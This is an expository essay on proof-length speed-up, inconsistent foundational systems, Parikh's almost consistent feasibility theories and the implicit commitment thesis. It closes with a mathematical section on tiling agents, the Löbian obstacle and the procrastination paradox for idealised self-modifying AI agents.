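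*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that the key lemma quantifies over properties, so first-order logic cannot express it. Proof assistants have checked versions of this proof. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reports that automatic provers for higher-order logic could find a short proof once people supplied suitable abbreviations.

The example compares two kinds of logic, not two theories of arithmetic. In any theory with induction for formulas containing D, premises 4 and 5 give D(x) for every x, and the conclusion follows in one more line. Mathematicians use induction freely, so they would never need the long proof.

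### How natural are these examples?

Kruskal's theorem and Ramsey's theorem are part of ordinary mathematics, and their finite forms don't mention proofs or codes. But logicians chose the size limits and the extra condition on H because they make the witnesses grow quickly. In 1998 Friedman conceded that his examples unprovable in certain stronger theories did not quite have a "high school" flavour. Weiermann (2004) proposes judging such results by their connections to other mathematics, and notes that studying where they become unprovable leads to analytic number theory and the counting of trees.

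All the arithmetical examples depend on enormous witnesses, so the method does not apply to Π1 sentences, which have no witness to measure. The four-colour theorem can be written as a Π1 sentence. Pudlák observed in 1998 that logicians could prove Π1 sentences unprovable in fragments of arithmetic only with self-referential constructions. He also judged that lower bounds on proof length existed only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. An ideal result would show that a theorem whose known proofs are all long, such as the four-colour theorem, has no short proof in a standard theory, but he called this "a very distant goal".

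Work since 2020 uses more natural axioms, but the sentences with shorter proofs are no more natural than before. *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* adds a well-known theorem as an axiom to a very weak base theory, but the sentences with shorter proofs state that certain towers of twos exist. The two sets of axioms for the algebra of the real numbers are also natural, but the sentences were designed to need axioms of high degree.

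Friedman has also conjectured that elementary arithmetic can prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement is only about finite objects. If he is right, these theorems never need stronger axioms, but the conjecture puts no limit on the length of their elementary proofs. In 1983 the mathematician Joel Spencer questioned the belief that "short interesting theorems have short proofs". In *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, a reply to a message quoting Spencer, Davis (1998) hoped that strong axioms of set theory would give "short neat proofs" where only unwieldy ones were available. The speed-up theorems make this possible in principle, but they don't identify any theorem for which it happens.

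## What happens when a strengthened system turns out inconsistent?

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and its proofs are very short. Suppose a theory has proofs of some sentence A and of its negation, with c symbols in total. For any sentence φ, "A or φ" follows from A, and φ then follows from "A or φ" and not-A. The length of this proof is at most a constant multiple of the sum of c and the length of φ. Every proof of φ contains φ, so no theory can have much shorter proofs when φ is long. An inconsistent theory therefore has the greatest speed-up possible, but its proofs are worthless as evidence because it proves not-φ just as quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that most standard logics allow this inference from a contradiction to any sentence, while paraconsistent logics reject it.

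The length c of the shortest contradiction matters in practice. If it is 10^100 symbols, nobody can write the contradiction down, and every proof that people do write might still have a true conclusion.

### Four systems that failed

Logicians have several times proposed a powerful new system and then found a contradiction in it.

| System | Proposed | Source of the contradiction | Refutation published |
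|---|---|---|---|
| Church's logic | 1932 | functions that apply to anything, including themselves | 1935 |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | sets defined by conditions about all classes | 1942 |
| Reinhardt's axiom | 1967 | a map of the universe of sets into itself | 1971 |
| Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | a type of all types | 1972 |

### Church's logic

Alonzo Church wanted to base mathematics on functions instead of sets. In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932), he called the existing ways of avoiding Russell's paradox "somewhat artificial". He let functions apply to themselves, and tried to avoid the paradox by allowing some of the resulting formulas to be neither true nor false. He could only conjecture that the system was consistent, and proposed to test it by working out its consequences.

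According to Seldin (2008) in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, Church discovered a contradiction very soon after writing the paper and changed the axioms in 1933. His student Stephen Kleene then developed the theory of whole numbers in the system. Kleene (1981) recalls in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that suspicions about the revised axioms arose in the autumn of 1933, and that he and Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction the following spring.

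They adapted Richard's paradox. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* explains, the system could list all the functions on whole numbers that it could define and prove total, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The system can also define the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 and prove it total, so g must be some f_k on the list. Then g(k) = f_k(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which is a contradiction.

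*The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (Curry, 1942) gave a much simpler argument that works in any logic with such functions and the usual rules for "if". Let B be any sentence.

1. Let H be the function that takes Y to "if Y(Y), then B", and let A be H(H). By the definition of H, A is the same as "if A, then B".
2. "If A, then A" is a law of logic. Replacing the second A gives "if A, then if A, then B".
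3. This simplifies to "if A, then B".
4. But "if A, then B" is A, so we have proved A. B follows.

This contradiction takes only a few lines, yet Curry published it seven years after Kleene and Rosser published theirs. A short contradiction can therefore be hard to find, even for specialists who know one exists.

Church had thought that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem might not apply to the system because it differed so much from the ones Gödel studied. Kleene remarks that Church was right, since the system is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement, including the statement of its own consistency.

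Church, Kleene and Rosser kept the part of the system that deals only with functions, now called the λ-calculus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi* dates Church's proof that this part is consistent to 1935. In 1940 Church used the λ-calculus in a new logic that gives every expression a type, which prevents functions from applying to themselves. Kleene rewrote his thesis to separate his results about which functions λ-expressions can compute from the inconsistent system. Of the theory he had developed in Church's full system, he kept only what the proof of inconsistency used.

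### Quine's *Mathematical Logic*

In 1937 Willard Van Orman Quine proposed New Foundations (NF), a set theory that restricts which formulas can define sets. A formula qualifies only if its variables can be numbered so that, whenever it contains "x is a member of y", y's number is one higher than x's. This rules out "x is not a member of x", the formula behind Russell's paradox. But NF had trouble with mathematical induction. Wang (1951) notes in *A formal system of logic* that nobody had proved in NF that the set of all sets is infinite.

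Quine's 1940 book therefore added classes, which the restriction does not apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations* traces the mistake to the axioms for sets, which allowed defining formulas to quantify over classes. This leads to the Burali-Forti paradox about ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-orderings:

1. The new axioms give a set of all orderings in which every non-empty class has a least member. They also give a set of the ordinals of these orderings.
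2. Induction, now available for classes, shows that the ordinals below any such ordinal α form an ordering of length α. NF cannot prove this in general, because the formula violates its restriction.
3. All these ordinals together form another such ordering. Let Ω be its length, so that Ω is itself one of the ordinals in the set.
4. By step 2, the ordinals below Ω have length Ω, the same as the whole set. But a well-ordering is always longer than the part of it below one of its members.

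The flaw went unnoticed for about a year. Rosser (1942), in *The Burali-Forti paradox*, recounts writing to Quine one September that he could not convince himself the system avoided the paradox. Quine was busy and asked Rosser to investigate, and by 24 October Quine had accepted Rosser's proof. That same month Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, derived the paradox independently. He assumed he had made an error, searched for it without success, and sent Quine the proof in December.

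Wang made a small repair, no longer letting formulas that quantify over classes define sets, and proved that the repaired system is consistent if NF is. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved NF consistent, with a proof checked in Lean, so the repaired system is consistent too. The publisher's description of Quine's revised *Mathematical Logic* (1951) refers to the removal of "minor inconsistencies", although a single contradiction made every statement provable in the first edition's system.

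### Reinhardt's axiom

Some axioms of set theory state that the universe of all sets has an elementary embedding into a collection M of sets. An elementary embedding is a map j such that whatever is true of a set x in the universe is true of j(x) in M. These axioms tend to get stronger as M becomes more like the universe. In 1967 William Reinhardt proposed the limiting case, in which M is the whole universe and j moves at least one set.

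Kenneth Kunen used the axiom of choice to refute the axiom in a 1971 paper. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves. Since j moves κ upwards and keeps the ordinals in order, κ is not a value of j. Let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j does not move λ.

1. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, which uses choice, there is a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to every infinite increasing sequence of ordinals below λ, with a special property. If a set of ordinals below λ has as many members as λ, then f takes every value below λ on the sequences from that set.
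2. Since j preserves truth and does not move λ, the function j(f) has the same property.
3. The values of j on the ordinals below λ form a set with as many members as λ. So j(f) takes the value κ on some sequence s from this set.
4. Every term of s is a value of j, so s = j(t) for some sequence t. Then κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)). But κ is not a value of j.

Set theorists kept weaker axioms in which j acts only on sets up to a level too low to include f. They have also studied Reinhardt's axiom without the axiom of choice, where Kunen's proof does not work.

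### A type of all types

In Per Martin-Löf's type theory, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. The first version, from 1971, had a type of all types that was also an object of itself, so a single definition could cover every type. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction related to the Burali-Forti paradox in this version. The contradiction gave an object of the empty type, and therefore a proof of a false proposition.

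Martin-Löf had already given an argument that would have implied the theory's consistency, but it relied on the same kind of assumption as the theory itself, and a consistency proof is no more reliable than the principles it uses.

Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a series of universes, each an object of the next. Seldin notes that Martin-Löf's later theory became the basis for Nuprl and that extensions of Girard's systems led to Coq. Nuprl is the proof assistant whose reflection rule prompted Rob Arthan's question to Solovay.

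### When is it safe to add Con(T)?

The axioms in these four systems asserted that new functions, sets, types or maps exist, which the reliability of earlier systems did not guarantee. Con(T) asserts only that the axioms of T do not lead to a contradiction, so it is true whenever T is consistent. But adding even a true axiom can cause a contradiction if T proves something false.

T + Con(T) is consistent if T is Σ1-sound, meaning that T proves only true Σ1 sentences:

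1. Suppose that T + Con(T) is inconsistent. Then T proves not-Con(T).
2. Not-Con(T) is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true. This means that T is inconsistent.
3. An inconsistent theory proves false Σ1 sentences such as 0 = 1, so T is not Σ1-sound after all.

T + Con(T) is then Σ1-sound as well. If it proves a Σ1 sentence σ, then T proves "not-Con(T) or σ". This disjunction is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so it is true. Since not-Con(T) is false, σ is true. We can therefore add the consistency of T + Con(T), and so on through every finite stage.

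T + Con(T) can be inconsistent even when T is consistent. Let U be PA + not-Con(PA). U is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of a contradiction in PA is also a proof in U. U + Con(U) is therefore inconsistent, even though Con(U) is true. The false axiom is not-Con(PA), which was already in U.

If T is Σ1-sound, adding the local reflection schema also keeps it consistent. Each axiom of the schema follows from T and true Π1 sentences. A contradiction would use only finitely many of these Π1 sentences, so T would refute their conjunction and prove a false Σ1 sentence.

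Adding uniform reflection safely requires more than Σ1-soundness. Let V be PA plus the false statement "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". V is Σ1-sound. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ, then PA + not-σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound, and hence that PA does not prove σ. PA + not-σ would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since its axioms are true and it is therefore consistent. But uniform reflection for V implies that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. This contradicts V's extra axiom, so adding uniform reflection to V makes it inconsistent. If T is sound, its uniform reflection axioms are true, so adding them is safe.

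### Can a theory have its own consistency as an axiom?

Con(T) is about T, not about T + Con(T). One might hope to avoid adding one consistency statement after another by using a single axiom that covers the new theory as well. The method that produced Φ gives a sentence C for which T proves

C if and only if Con(T + C).

Let S be T + C. Then S proves Con(S), so by the second incompleteness theorem, under its usual conditions, S is inconsistent however reliable T is. Dan Willard has constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency, but they are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product.

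If S proves Con(S) in c symbols, then S also has a proof of a contradiction of length at most polynomial in c. The argument for the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound gives an S-proof of the sentence Φ_m, "This sentence has no S-proof of at most m symbols". The length of this S-proof is at most c plus a power of log m. When m is a suitable multiple of c, the proof has fewer than m symbols, and it leads to a contradiction whose length is at most a power of m.

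### Parikh's almost consistent theories

Rohit Parikh designed inconsistent theories in which even the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long to write out in practice. These theories formalise Alexander Esenin-Volpin's idea of "feasible" numbers, which people can actually count to. If a number is feasible, so is the next one, yet some number, such as 10^12, is not feasible. This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

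Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, presents the theory as PA with a new predicate F, for "is feasible", and these axioms:

- F(0).
- If F(x), then F(x + 1).
- If F(x) and F(y), then F(x + y) and F(x × y).
- If F(x) and x = y, then F(y).
- If F(x) and y < x, then F(y).
- Not F(θ), where θ is an expression for one particular number.

The theory has no induction for formulas that contain F, since induction would immediately prove that every number is feasible. It is still inconsistent, because starting from F(0) and repeatedly adding 1 eventually gives F(θ). In the version Buss describes, the language has a symbol for every primitive recursive function, so a short expression θ can name an enormous number.

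Parikh proved that if a sentence B does not contain F and has a short enough proof in this theory relative to θ, then PA also proves B. So if PA is consistent, no proof that short ends in 0 = 1.

Albert Dragalin later proved a similar theorem by cut elimination, which removes the lemmas about F from a proof and leaves only claims about the feasibility of particular numbers. If θ is larger than all of these numbers, we can interpret F(x) as "x is less than θ". Every axiom about F that the proof uses is then true for the numbers involved, so the proof becomes a proof in PA.

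The required θ is enormous. For a proof with N lines, Dragalin's bound requires θ to exceed a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 39N fours with 39N at the top. For a ten-line proof, that height is a tower of 390 fours with 390 at the top. Parikh's bound depends only on the number of certain axioms and quantifiers involving F, but it also grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

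### How short can the contradiction be?

Adding 1 until we reach θ takes about θ steps, but lemmas allow much shorter proofs. Carbone gives an example that uses the multiplication axiom only once:

1. If F(x), then F(x × x). So for every x, F(x) implies F(x²).
2. Applying this lemma twice shows that F(x) implies F(x⁴).
3. Applying the new lemma twice gives x^16, then x^256, and so on. Each round squares the exponent.
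4. F(2) holds, so after n rounds, F holds of 2 to the power 2^(2^n).

With n rounds, the proof has at most 10n + 7 lines. Two rounds prove F(65,536) in at most 27 lines, and ten rounds prove F(2^(2^1024)) in at most 107. So we cannot determine how large θ needs to be from the number of times a proof uses the axioms about F.

More complicated lemmas shorten the proof of a contradiction further. Carbone uses Solovay's method of shrinking cuts, which also produced the tower speed-up of GB over ZF. Let F₁(x) mean "for every z, if F(z), then F(z^x)", define F₂ from F₁ in the same way, and so on. Each of these properties holds of 2. Combining them proves F of a tower of n + 1 twos in a number of lines proportional to n. So if θ is a tower of 1,001 twos, the theory proves a contradiction in a constant times 1,000 lines.

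This shows that no fixed number of nested exponentials would be enough in Parikh's theorem, and Carbone calls Parikh's bound optimal in this sense. A wide gap remains between a tower of height n and the much larger numbers in the theorem, and Carbone says it is open whether Dragalin's bound is optimal.

Carbone also explains why these proofs are so short. A graph can trace each occurrence of F through a proof, from where it enters to where later steps use it. In the proof by repeated squaring, this graph has cycles because the proof keeps reusing the lemma about x² with larger numbers. An N-line proof of F(m) without cycles yields an explicit arithmetical expression for a number at least as large as m, and the number of symbols in that expression is at most exponential in N. Since such an expression needs at least a constant multiple of log m symbols, a proof without cycles has at least a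 constant multiple of log log m lines. When m is a tower of n twos, this is still a constant multiple of a tower of n − 2 twos.

### Does the inconsistent theory shorten reliable proofs?

Carbone gives a short proof that θ is at least as large as some other large number m:

1. Suppose that θ < m.
2. The theory has a short proof of F(m), by repeated squaring.
3. Every number below a feasible number is feasible, so F(θ).
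4. This contradicts the axiom "not F(θ)", so θ is not less than m.

If θ is above the bound in Parikh's theorem, the conclusion is true and PA proves it too. We cannot obtain a PA-proof by rearranging these steps, because they use no information about how θ is defined. Parikh's theorem also does not guarantee a short PA-proof, since removing the lemmas can make the proof non-elementarily longer. Carbone suggests that the inconsistent theory might therefore have some speed-up over PA.

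The saving is of little use in this example, because the same steps would "prove" θ ≥ m even if θ were smaller than m. We can trust the result only if we already know that θ is above the bound for a proof of this length, and any such θ is larger than m.

Replacing "not F(θ)" with "some number is not feasible" gives a consistent theory, because the theory holds in any structure that satisfies PA but also contains infinitely large numbers, with F(x) meaning that x is an ordinary finite number. Carbone shows that if an N-line proof of a sentence without F has no cycles in the paths of F, PA can prove the same sentence in at most a constant multiple of N² lines. The argument does not extend to proofs with cycles, which made it possible to reach a tower of twos so quickly.

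## Is shortening proofs a reason to accept an axiom?

An axiom that shortens proofs is useful, but the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem shows that a false axiom can shorten them as much as a true one. Some philosophers nevertheless count simpler proofs as evidence for an axiom. Others argue that the consistency statement Con(T) needs no such evidence, because anyone who accepts T is already committed to Con(T).

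### Gödel's argument from success

In 1947 Gödel published a paper on the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle. He hoped new axioms would settle it and considered what could justify them. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) traces two kinds of reason for accepting an axiom to Gödel's paper. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom follows from the concept of set, and an extrinsic reason is that it has good consequences.

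Gödel's main extrinsic test of an axiom was whether it had "verifiable" consequences, meaning theorems we can prove without the axiom but whose proofs become "considerably simpler and easier to discover" with it. With the axiom, one proof might also replace many separate ones.

The model for this test is natural science. In *Russell's mathematical logic* (1944), Gödel describes Bertrand Russell's comparison of axioms with laws of nature. A law of physics need not be obvious if it lets us derive what we observe, and in mathematics the evident truths of logic take the place of observations.

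In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) shows that mathematicians have defended even the standard axioms in this way. Ernst Zermelo published the first axioms for set theory in 1908 to secure a proof that every set can be well-ordered. Later authors defended the axiom of infinity by arguing that finite sets alone cannot provide the real numbers. But these defences appeal to results that would be unavailable without the axiom, not to shorter proofs of results already known.

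Barton and colleagues also quote two critics of extrinsic reasons. Mary Tiles finds it circular to justify the foundations of mathematics by their consequences. William Tait warns that we might accept an axiom because of its success even though it contradicts something the concept of set requires.

### What can verifiable consequences show?

The speed-up theorems raise a more specific problem, which is that checking the consequences of α against T can reveal that T + α is inconsistent, but cannot distinguish a true α from a false one that is consistent with T. If T + α is consistent and proves φ, and T either proves or refutes φ, then T must prove φ, because otherwise T + α would both prove and refute it. So every consistent extension of T agrees with T on every question that T can settle. For example, the axiom not-Con(PA) is false but passes every such check against PA.

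A very large speed-up also makes the check impossible to carry out. To verify a consequence, someone has to prove it without the new axiom, and nobody can do this if every such proof has 10^50 symbols.

To pass Gödel's test, however, an axiom must make proofs easier to discover as well as shorter, and ideally the new proofs should unify results that previously seemed separate. Not-Con(PA) gives a two-line proof of "PA is inconsistent, or program n eventually halts", but it does not help anyone find out whether the program halts. Barton and colleagues argue that both intrinsic and extrinsic reasons are really about explanation. The two-line proof also fails by that standard, because it is the same for every program and so cannot explain why a particular one halts.

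There is a case for Con(PA) on these broader grounds. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that PA + Con(PA) fits a pattern among the theories mathematicians use. These theories line up in order of consistency strength, and repeatedly adding reflection principles is a common way to move up the order. Adding Con(PA) is the first such step above PA. The paper presents the ordering as an observed regularity, not a theorem. This argument does not depend on how much Con(PA) shortens proofs.

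### Strong theories as instruments

One can also use an axiom without believing it. Paseau's *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence* describes mathematical instrumentalists as treating the more abstract parts of mathematics as a tool for establishing elementary statements. David Hilbert called the abstract part ideal mathematics and the elementary part real mathematics, and he wanted to prove in real mathematics that ideal mathematics is consistent. Such a proof would show that ideal mathematics is reliable for Π1 sentences, since a consistent theory containing Q proves no false Π1 sentences. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, real mathematics apparently cannot prove even its own consistency.

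In the 1990 thesis *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs*, Aleksandar Ignjatović challenged the idea that a stronger theory is dispensable if it is conservative for real statements. Conservativity means that every real statement the stronger theory proves also has a proof without it. Ignjatović's argument used the non-elementary speed-up of IΣ1 over primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which philosophers often identify with Hilbert's real mathematics. Some equations have short proofs in IΣ1 but none in PRA that anyone could write down. Someone who believes such an equation because of its IΣ1-proof therefore cannot replace that proof with one in PRA.

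The result does not apply to every tool. In *On mathematical instrumentalism*, Caldon and Ignjatović (2005) show that theories from reverse mathematics that formalise powerful principles have only polynomial speed-up over IΣ1. Someone who accepts IΣ1 can therefore do without these principles in practice as well as in principle. The large savings come from induction for Σ1 formulas rather than from the infinite sets that worried Hilbert.

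An instrumentalist could reply that knowing a PRA-proof exists is enough. PRA can prove, by cut elimination, that every equation provable in IΣ1 is also provable in PRA. So a short IΣ1-proof of an equation yields a short PRA-proof that the equation has a PRA-proof. But to conclude that the equation is true, the instrumentalist must assume that PRA proves no false equations. That assumption is equivalent to Con(PRA), which PRA does not prove.

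The philosopher Michael Detlefsen tried to show that consistency can have a finitary proof despite Gödel's theorem. Zach's *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism* reproduces Ignjatović's summary of the proposal, which uses a form of the ω-rule. This rule infers "for every x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. If φ(x) is "x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1", the conclusion is Con(PA). Detlefsen held that one form of this rule is finitary but that PA cannot formalise it, so the unprovability of Con(PA) in PA would not rule out a finitary proof.

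Nobody can write out infinitely many premises, so a usable rule has to start from a proof that all of them are provable. The general form of such a rule is the reflection rule with a variable, which is as strong as the uniform reflection schema. Ignjatović argued that Detlefsen's version was unacceptable as stated. A modified rule leads to a partial version of Hilbert's programme that logicians had already studied, but the 1990 thesis concludes that purely finitary reasoning cannot justify it.

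Instrumentalists can also give up the demand for a proof. Paseau argues that Gödel's theorem does not defeat every form of instrumentalism once we allow inductive reasons in mathematics.

### Does accepting T already commit us to Con(T)?

According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to certain statements that the axioms do not prove, such as the theory's consistency. The philosopher Walter Dean named the thesis while arguing against it. The thesis is appealing partly because it would be strange to accept every axiom of PA and add that PA might be inconsistent.

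One argument for the implicit commitment thesis is that the axioms of T are true and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true, and T therefore does not prove 0 = 1. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument is a proof of Con(T) in T plus a theory of truth, which makes the commitment explicit. The theory of truth needs its own justification.

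Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead. A statement is mathematically certain for us if we have no mathematical grounds for doubting it.

1. Suppose that the axioms of T are certain, under a description that lets us recognise them.
2. It is certain that if the axioms hold and T proves φ, then φ holds.
3. Certainty carries over from premises to conclusions. So it is certain that if T proves φ, then φ.

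This gives the local reflection schema, and therefore Con(T). Brauer suggests Q as a theory whose axioms are certain. The argument also applies to the theory with the reflection axioms added, and can be repeated from there. Brauer infers that we can never be certain that a given computable list of axioms yields exactly the certain statements. If we were certain of this, the consistency of the list would be certain too, but the list would not prove it.

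The argument depends mostly on line 2. Suppose T has finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem. If T proved line 2 for some φ, it would also prove "if Pr_T(φ), then φ", and so, by Löb's theorem, φ itself. T therefore cannot prove line 2 for any φ that it does not prove. Brauer considers line 2 obvious, and it is hard to imagine how it could fail, but it is not a neutral starting point for someone who wants a reason to go beyond T, because accepting it already goes beyond what T proves.

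Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories we accept with less than certainty. A similar argument for justified belief would imply that nobody can justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. That seems too strong, since the first edition of Quine's *Mathematical Logic* was inconsistent, yet its readers may well have had good reasons to trust it.

For such theories, there are two weaker versions of the thesis. The first is the practical point that relying on T makes sense only if T does not prove everything. But Brauer notes that one of Parikh's almost consistent theories could still be reliable in practice, and that a practical need for Con(T) is not evidence that Con(T) is true. Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh defend the second version, that someone who accepts a theory is entitled to assume its reflection principles without first justifying them. Philosophers usually regard this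 kind of entitlement as weaker than a justification.

### Dean's objection

Dean argues that some theories are "epistemically stable", meaning that there is a coherent reason for accepting them that does not support anything beyond them. Colclough (2024) points out that this is incompatible with the implicit commitment thesis. Dean gives two examples:

- Tait's finitist accepts the methods of PRA because they rely only on an intuitive grasp of finite sequences.
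- Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures exactly the truths of finite mathematics, which we can see to be true from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers.

Dean also notes that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction. For PA, uniform reflection implies induction up to ε0 for every arithmetical formula. Someone might accept ordinary induction without feeling committed to induction up to ε0.

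Brauer replies that Tait's finitist accepts individual methods but has no description of PRA as a whole. The finitist therefore cannot recognise Con(PRA) as a statement about the methods they accept, so the thesis does not apply. But Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the fully general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker version.

### Two principles that give reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai reject the idea of stable theories altogether. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, derive uniform reflection from two principles that do not mention it:

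- Invariance: if a simple procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same theorem in T, and a weak theory can verify this, then accepting T commits us to everything that accepting T′ does.
- Axiomatic reflection: if a weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then accepting T commits us to "for every x, φ(x)".

The weak theory is elementary arithmetic (EA), and T must contain it. For any formula φ, the argument has three steps:

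1. For all numbers p and n, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p does code such a proof, T proves φ(n). If it does not, T can show this by calculation. EA can verify this argument for all p and n at once.
2. Let T′ be EA with all these sentences as axioms. By step 1, a simple procedure turns T′-proofs into T-proofs, so by invariance, accepting T commits us to whatever accepting T′ does.
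3. EA can recognise the new axioms by their shape. By axiomatic reflection, accepting T′ commits us to "for all p and n, if p codes a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". This is uniform reflection for φ.

Neither principle alone goes beyond PA. Invariance is satisfied if accepting a theory commits us only to the theory itself, and axiomatic reflection adds nothing to the usual axioms of PA. Together, the principles give exactly T plus uniform reflection, unless we apply them again to the result.

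If axiomatic reflection only required each case to be an axiom, and did not require EA to prove the general claim, it would imply that accepting PA commits us to Con(ZFC), assuming ZFC (standard set theory) is consistent. Let PA* be PA with every true sentence of the form Con_ZFC(n) as an extra axiom. PA can already prove each of these by calculation, so PA* has the same theorems as PA. If ZFC is consistent, Con_ZFC(n) is an axiom of PA* for every n. EA cannot prove this general claim, so the actual principle does not commit us to Con(ZFC) in this way.

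The 2022 version of invariance allows procedures that lengthen proofs by any elementary function. Łełyk and Nicolai later showed that polynomial-time procedures are enough. With such procedures, T′ has at most polynomial speed-up over T, so the derivation of reflection does not depend on treating theories with very different proof lengths as equivalent.

Łełyk and Nicolai use the argument against Dean. They say that anyone who accepts PA must be able to recognise its axioms, and that this is enough for the two principles to apply. A defender of Isaacson could still reject the combination. Under invariance, PA and T′ are equally acceptable because of what they prove, while axiomatic reflection depends on how the axioms of T′ are listed. Someone whose reasons support each sentence in the list separately might not accept the generalisation.

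Adding reflection can also be unsafe, even for someone committed to it. Łełyk and Nicolai mention FS, a theory of truth that proves only true sentences of arithmetic. That could be a good reason to accept FS, but adding uniform reflection for FS makes the theory inconsistent.

### Is Con(T) a new assumption?

Con(T) is new in the sense that T does not prove it. Whether it needs new evidence depends on why someone accepts T. If they accept PA because its axioms are true of the natural numbers, the same reason supports Con(PA). If they accept T because nobody has found a contradiction in it, they have direct but inconclusive evidence for Con(T), and little evidence for the reflection axioms for more complicated sentences. On Isaacson's view, Con(PA) needs a separate argument, which the shorter proofs do not provide.

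As Pudlák warned, a theorem with no ZF-proof short enough to write down might still have a short proof in ZF + Con(ZF). If the implicit commitment thesis is right, accepting ZF already commits us to Con(ZF), so we could use the shorter proof without taking on anything new. The same reasoning would let us add the consistency of ZF + Con(ZF), and so on. Showing that the theorem was out of reach for someone who accepts ZF would therefore require a lower bound on its proof length in every theory in this series.

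## What does each step down a chain of successor theories cost?

Someone who accepts a theory can move to a stronger one by adding reflection axioms. But an agent that hands its work to a successor may be able to justify only a successor with a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem for idealised AI agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

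### Why the parent needs reflection

Suppose an agent uses a theory T and performs an action b only if it has a T-proof of Good(b), a sentence stating that b meets the agent's goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Good(b) states that the expected utility of b is at least that of a default action, such as doing nothing. One component of the agent suggests b and supplies a proof. The agent checks the proof and performs the default action if the check fails.

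One possible action is to build a successor that works in the same way but uses a theory U. Leaving its own program unchanged for the next step also counts as building a successor. The parent does not know which action the successor will choose, so it needs an argument that covers all of them:

1. Suppose that the successor performs b, and that b is not the default action.
2. Then the successor has a U-proof of Good(b), so Pr_U(Good(b)).
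3. If Pr_U(Good(b)), then Good(b).
4. So b meets the goal.

The parent can prove line 2 by inspecting the successor's program. Line 3 is an instance of uniform reflection for U. Let Trust(U) be the sentence "for every b, if Pr_U(Good(b)), then Good(b)".

Now suppose that U is T itself and that T proves Trust(T). If T proves "every action is good", then it proves Good(b) for each b, so by Trust(T) every action is good. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves the reflection axiom for "every action is good". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is good. For Fallenstein and Soares's agent, this would mean that no action is worse than the default. An agent therefore cannot justify a successor that uses the same theory in this way unless it can already prove that every action is acceptable, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

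Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that, if left unchanged, it would happen to use an inconsistency to approve the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

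One cannot remove the obstacle by adding Trust(T) for the enlarged theory itself. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the goal is met either way, the agent waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory and presses the button by default cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button.

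### The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2

The simplest solution is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor. Let T+1 be T with the uniform reflection schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 with the schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+7 can approve a successor that uses T+6, because T+7 proves Trust(T+6). That successor can approve one that uses T+5. The seventh successor uses T itself, so it cannot approve another agent by this argument.

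Such a chain always ends because the number after the plus sign decreases at each step. One can extend the hierarchy past the finite stages by letting T+ω contain the axioms of every T+n, then continuing to T+(ω+1). An agent that starts at one of these later stages can have more successors, but its chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

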